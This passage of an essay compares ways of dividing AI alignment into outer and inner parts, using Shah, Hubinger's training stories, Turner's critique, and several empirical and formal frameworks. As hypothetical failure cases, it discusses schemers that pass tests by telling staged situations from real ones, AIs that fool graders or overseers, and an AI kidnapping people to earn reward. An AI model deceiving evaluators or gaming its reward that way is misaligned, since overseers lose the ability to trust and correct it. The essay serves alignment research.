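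Shah concludes that the terms are useful for planning how to build safe systems, but not for classifying failures. Developers following such a plan might first decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that provides it. They would then look for new situations where the AI would act badly, and train on those situations or change the architecture. Even for plans, Shah would rather talk about feedback quality and the distribution of the data, because the words "outer" and "inner" mislead people.

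The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the terms in a similar way. In an interview that Alex Turner (2022) quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Christiano doubts that one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which people first develop an objective that captures what they want, then build a system that has internalised this objective and pursues nothing else.

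### Keeping the line at the loss

A commenter on Shah's quiz defended the old distinction for any training that judges an AI only by its external behaviour. On this view, a failure is outer if the AI was rewarded during training for doing something its designers didn't want, and inner otherwise. Neither scenario in the quiz includes such a reward, so both are inner failures by this test.

This test classifies both scenarios the same way, as it should. It is also much easier to apply than the definitions based on what ideal training would produce, and it helps designers choose a remedy. If they find bad feedback, they can repair the feedback process; otherwise they have to vary the training situations or change how the model generalises.

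The commenter accepted one large limitation of the split. He thinks judging an AI purely by its behaviour is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the terms "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once the reward also depends on the AI's thoughts or motives. Shah thinks the split can be extended to that case by counting feedback as good if it rewards the right action done for the right reason. Shah objects instead that most real failures are a mixture of outer and inner. Human raters make some mistakes in any large training run, and nobody has said how many bad ratings turn an inner failure into an outer one.

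That objection has little force when a short program computes the reward, as in CoinRun, because reviewers can run the program. It matters much more for language models, whose feedback comes from thousands of human ratings or from another network.

### Agreeing on who is responsible for what

Some of the disagreement seems to come from systems with a narrow job. An AI rewarded for each correct answer to a question might kidnap people and force them to ask it easy questions. This failure looks outer, because a reward that penalised kidnapping might have prevented it. But it also looks inner, because rewarding correct answers seems right for a system meant to answer questions, and an AI trained that way should presumably learn not to kidnap anyone.

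One proposal is to agree in advance which problems to handle through the reward and which through the training process. A team could decide that whoever writes the reward is responsible for scoring each situation that comes up in training, and whoever runs the training is responsible for choosing the situations and for what the model does in new ones. Under that agreement, the CoinRun agent's failure belongs to the training side. A team that also lets the reward writer choose the levels would assign it to the reward side. Neither team is wrong, since the agreement exists to divide up work.

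The weakness is that one side of the agreement is much easier to keep, since designers can check a reward before training but not an inductive bias. An agreement ensures that somebody works on kidnapping, but it doesn't make the work easier. It also lets the labels' meanings vary between teams, so a paper that reports an "inner" failure would need to state which agreement it uses.

A commenter thought the deeper confusion was between dangers and the steps of a plan, and the person who made the proposal agreed. People use "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" for two ways things could go wrong, but "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for two steps of one particular plan. Developers can deal with a danger without carrying out the matching step. For example, they can guard against inner misalignment by restricting and monitoring an AI so closely that it can't do much harm, without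 having solved inner alignment.

### Training stories

Hubinger, who helped coin the terms, later proposed a different framework, the *training story*, which has two parts. The *training goal* describes the model the designers hope to get, including roughly how it works inside. The *training rationale* explains why training will produce that model.

He explained the change by saying that "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" of outer and inner alignment was to assume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss and then get a model that optimises for it. In a training story, a model that optimises for the loss is only one possible training goal. Designers may use a loss because it tends to produce a model they like, even if they wouldn't want any model to pursue that loss.

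The rationale consists of *constraints* and *nudges*. Constraints are things that must be true of any model that comes out of training, such as performing well on the data. Nudges are reasons to expect one of the models that meet the constraints over the others. Inductive biases therefore have an obvious place in a training story, whereas people disagreed about where they belonged in the split between outer and inner alignment.

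In the two-weight model, for example, the designers' training goal is the weights $(5, 0)$, but the only constraint is $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, which an entire line of models satisfies. If training starts at $(0, 0)$, it moves the weights towards $(1, 2)$, and anyone who writes down the rationale will see that it leads to the wrong model. The designers can fix this without deciding whether the problem was outer or inner, either by adding the example $(1, 0) \to 5$ or by starting at $(4, -2)$.

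Training stories are harder to write for large models. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, a summary that Hubinger did not check, applies the framework to several older proposals. One was to train an AI by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation, while people inspect its internals. The training goal in this proposal was too vague. The summary's author could find no description of an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation robust, let alone a reason why training would favour that algorithm over others that also cooperate in training.

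Another proposal did better. It trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model and tools for inspecting it, and checks during training discard models that seem unsafe. The author could describe in some detail what the finished model might be doing when it answers a question. The weak point was the rationale, because the inspection tools weren't good enough to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

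Nobody can yet write a complete training story, because researchers can't describe how a trustworthy large model would work internally or derive which of several well-behaved models training will select. Early readers often objected that training stories only divided the problem differently and made it no smaller. I think that's fair as far as solving alignment goes. But a developer who tries to write a training story finds out which part is missing, which they wouldn't learn from labelling a failure outer or inner.

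### Dropping the split

Turner goes further than Hubinger. He compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He points out that a loss produces a series of updates that each change the network a little, and the finished network has whatever habits and values those updates built up.

Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The treats work well for getting the dog to stand, even though they don't represent the trainer's goal, since the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws. Designers who insist that the reward must represent their goal rule out methods like this one.

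Turner also rejects the other half of the plan, in which the model comes to care about its score. Suppose a grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an AI wants high estimates rather than diamonds. The AI has a reason to look for any plan that gets a huge estimate without producing diamonds, and Turner is 95% confident that every such grader can be fooled in ways that have nothing to do with what it should measure. The designers would then need a grader that an AI much cleverer than they are can't fool. He thinks this is probably harder than the whole alignment problem.

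Turner's evidence that values can form in another way comes from people. Human brains have circuits that produce reward, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to activate them. Past rewards shaped him into someone who protects his friends. Under the split, the soldier's values count as an inner alignment failure, and Turner argues that all human values arose this way. He treats that as modest evidence against the split, about one bit, which would double the odds against it.

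The best reply to the argument about graders is that it relies on an unnecessarily demanding version of outer alignment. A reward only has to hold up against the AI in training, with the abilities it actually has. That AI may be no cleverer than its overseers, and it can even help them check its work. Christiano made a similar point about his own plan in comments on a draft of Turner's essay, saying that the reward doesn't have to be exactly right as long as the agent can't predict where it departs from what people want.

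Others question whether viewing the loss as a chisel makes alignment any easier. One reader agreed with Turner about how losses work, but concluded that designers have even less control over what they get. To shape a network well, designers have to know how each training update changes it, and this depends on the inductive bias. Turner's own example of a poorly understood case is an AI rewarded whenever it makes a person smile. He argues that nobody can yet say what it would learn, but doesn't claim that it would turn out well.

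People on Turner's side often use parenting as an example. Parents reward behaviour in small children that they wouldn't want to see in a determined adult, and most children turn out fine. A critic answered that these good outcomes have very little to do with parents understanding how children generalise. Children share their parents' genes and grow up in similar surroundings, so they would end up fairly similar anyway. An AI doesn't have these advantages, although its designers control its reward and learning process much more closely than parents control a child's.

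In practice, Turner and the defenders of the split disagree less than their slogans suggest. He thinks it is fine to reward a chess program for winning, because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win. He also describes a version of the split that Hubinger gave him privately, in which training aims to produce a model whose goal is the one the reward describes. For example, a person might watch an agent through one-way glass and press a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. The agent could fool the person by putting a fake picture behind the glass, but on this version that doesn't matter as long as training produces an agent that really wants gold coins. Turner called this version "pretty lax" and said it was compatible with some of his own ideas. He also wrote a dialogue to represent Hubinger's view, which Hubinger accepted as reasonable. The remaining disagreement in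 that dialogue is about how much extra feedback would be needed to rule out silver coins and deception.

### A loss that matches human costs

Some experimental evidence also supports the claim that a good loss needn't look like the goal. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so engineers often build this into the loss. The researchers trained one set of networks on a loss that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. They trained another set on the ordinary unweighted loss, then used a formula to adjust its predictions for the same 99-to-1 weighting.

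The researchers then scored both sets of networks on the weighted loss, which reflects what the doctors care about. Over five runs, the networks trained on it averaged 0.805 and the others averaged 0.749, where lower is better. The same thing happened with three other lung and heart conditions, with a different choice of weights, and with two sets of ordinary photographs. The gains ranged from about 1% to 27%. When they counted the value of the final diagnoses instead, the gap was smaller, and for two of the conditions it disappeared.

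Their explanation is that a loss affects two things, what the network predicts given what it knows and how much it gains by knowing more. If only two classes exist and the true chance of pneumonia is $q$, the best prediction under the weighted loss is

$$p = \frac{99\,q}{99\,q + (1 - q)}$$

With weighted training, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of about 92%, and a patient with a 50% chance gets 99%. These predictions are suitably cautious, but they are so close that the network gains little by learning to tell the patients apart. Under the ordinary loss it predicts 10% and 50%, so it gains more from learning the difference, and the formula can convert these figures to 92% and 99% after training. For very low or very high chances the effect is reversed, so the researchers acknowledge that weighted training could be better on some easier problems.

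These networks label pictures and have no goals, so the results are no evidence about what a chess player or a schemer would come to want. The results do undermine the idea that the loss closest to human preferences is automatically the best one to train on. The doctors' costs were still needed, and here they went into the conversion formula.

Autor and colleagues define the split differently. *External alignment* means that the loss leads to a system that serves people best, and *internal alignment* means that training on a loss produces the model that does best on that loss. The weighted networks are not internally aligned, because other networks do better on the loss the weighted ones were trained on. The remedy was to change the loss, so an engineer who classed this as an inner failure and left the loss alone would miss it.

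### From one objective to many requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes describing what people want with a large collection of separate requirements, which avoids having to choose a single objective. Each requirement consists of a loss, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive roughly like a human on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations.

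The thresholds matter because a system can have a good average despite disastrous failures. A car that imitates routine driving slightly better than another may have a lower average loss even though it handles rare hazards much worse. With separate requirements, routine driving that is better than required can't make up for a collision.

Developers train on some of the requirements and hold others back. Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation, of whether a model that meets the requirements it trained on also meets the ones it has never seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a formula for how much testing it takes to answer this for a finished model. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developers want the model to miss no more than 5% of the requirements by more than 0.1. By this formula, it is enough to draw 120 new requirements at random, test the model on 35 examples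 of each, and accept it only if it passes every one. A model that falls short of the standard then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

This guarantee holds however the model was produced, so developers can use it without knowing the inductive bias. But it covers only the collection from which they drew the requirements. If nobody thought to move the coin, the CoinRun agent passes. The guarantee also covers only behaviour in the test situations, so a schemer that can tell a staged hazard from a real one could pass too.

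Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and when a model that learns some requirements will also meet the others. The first question is close to the old outer alignment problem, and the second to the inner one. Their framework does redraw the line in one useful way, because each requirement includes its own data. Finding a coin in a random place is therefore a different requirement from finding one by the wall.

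### Four failures under three definitions

The objective can be defined as the loss alone, the loss and the training data, or the loss, the data and the inductive bias. The table applies each definition to four failures. With the loss alone, a failure is outer if the loss or reward was wrong. With the data added, it is outer if the unwanted model gets the best possible score on the training data. With the bias added as well, it is outer if the unwanted model is the one that all three together select.

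| Failure | Loss only | Loss and data | Loss, data and bias | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, start at $(0,0)$, 5 wanted on $(1,0)$ | inner | outer | outer | Another example, or another start |
| CoinRun, coin always by the wall | inner | outer | outer | Moving the coin in some levels |
| Schemer that wins because its goal is simpler | inner | outer if its loss ties with the saint's, inner if slightly higher | outer | Unknown; perhaps a penalty on long reasoning |
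| Behaviour that the reward wrongly favours in training | outer | outer | outer | Correcting the reward |

A split based only on the loss separates the last row from the others, which is the distinction someone needs when deciding whether to look for a mistake in the reward. It doesn't distinguish the CoinRun agent from the schemer, even though moving the coin in training fixes the first and nobody has a tested remedy for the second.

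Including the data lets designers see whether the training score could have ruled out the unwanted model. In the first two rows it could not, but with new examples it could. In the schemer's case the label is a poor guide, because it changes if scheming even slightly lowers the model's performance, and such a small difference is unlikely to matter to anyone choosing a remedy.

With the bias included, every row counts as an outer failure, so this definition can't separate outer failures from inner ones. It is still useful for prediction, because anyone estimating how likely a schemer is has to account for the bias, whatever they call it.
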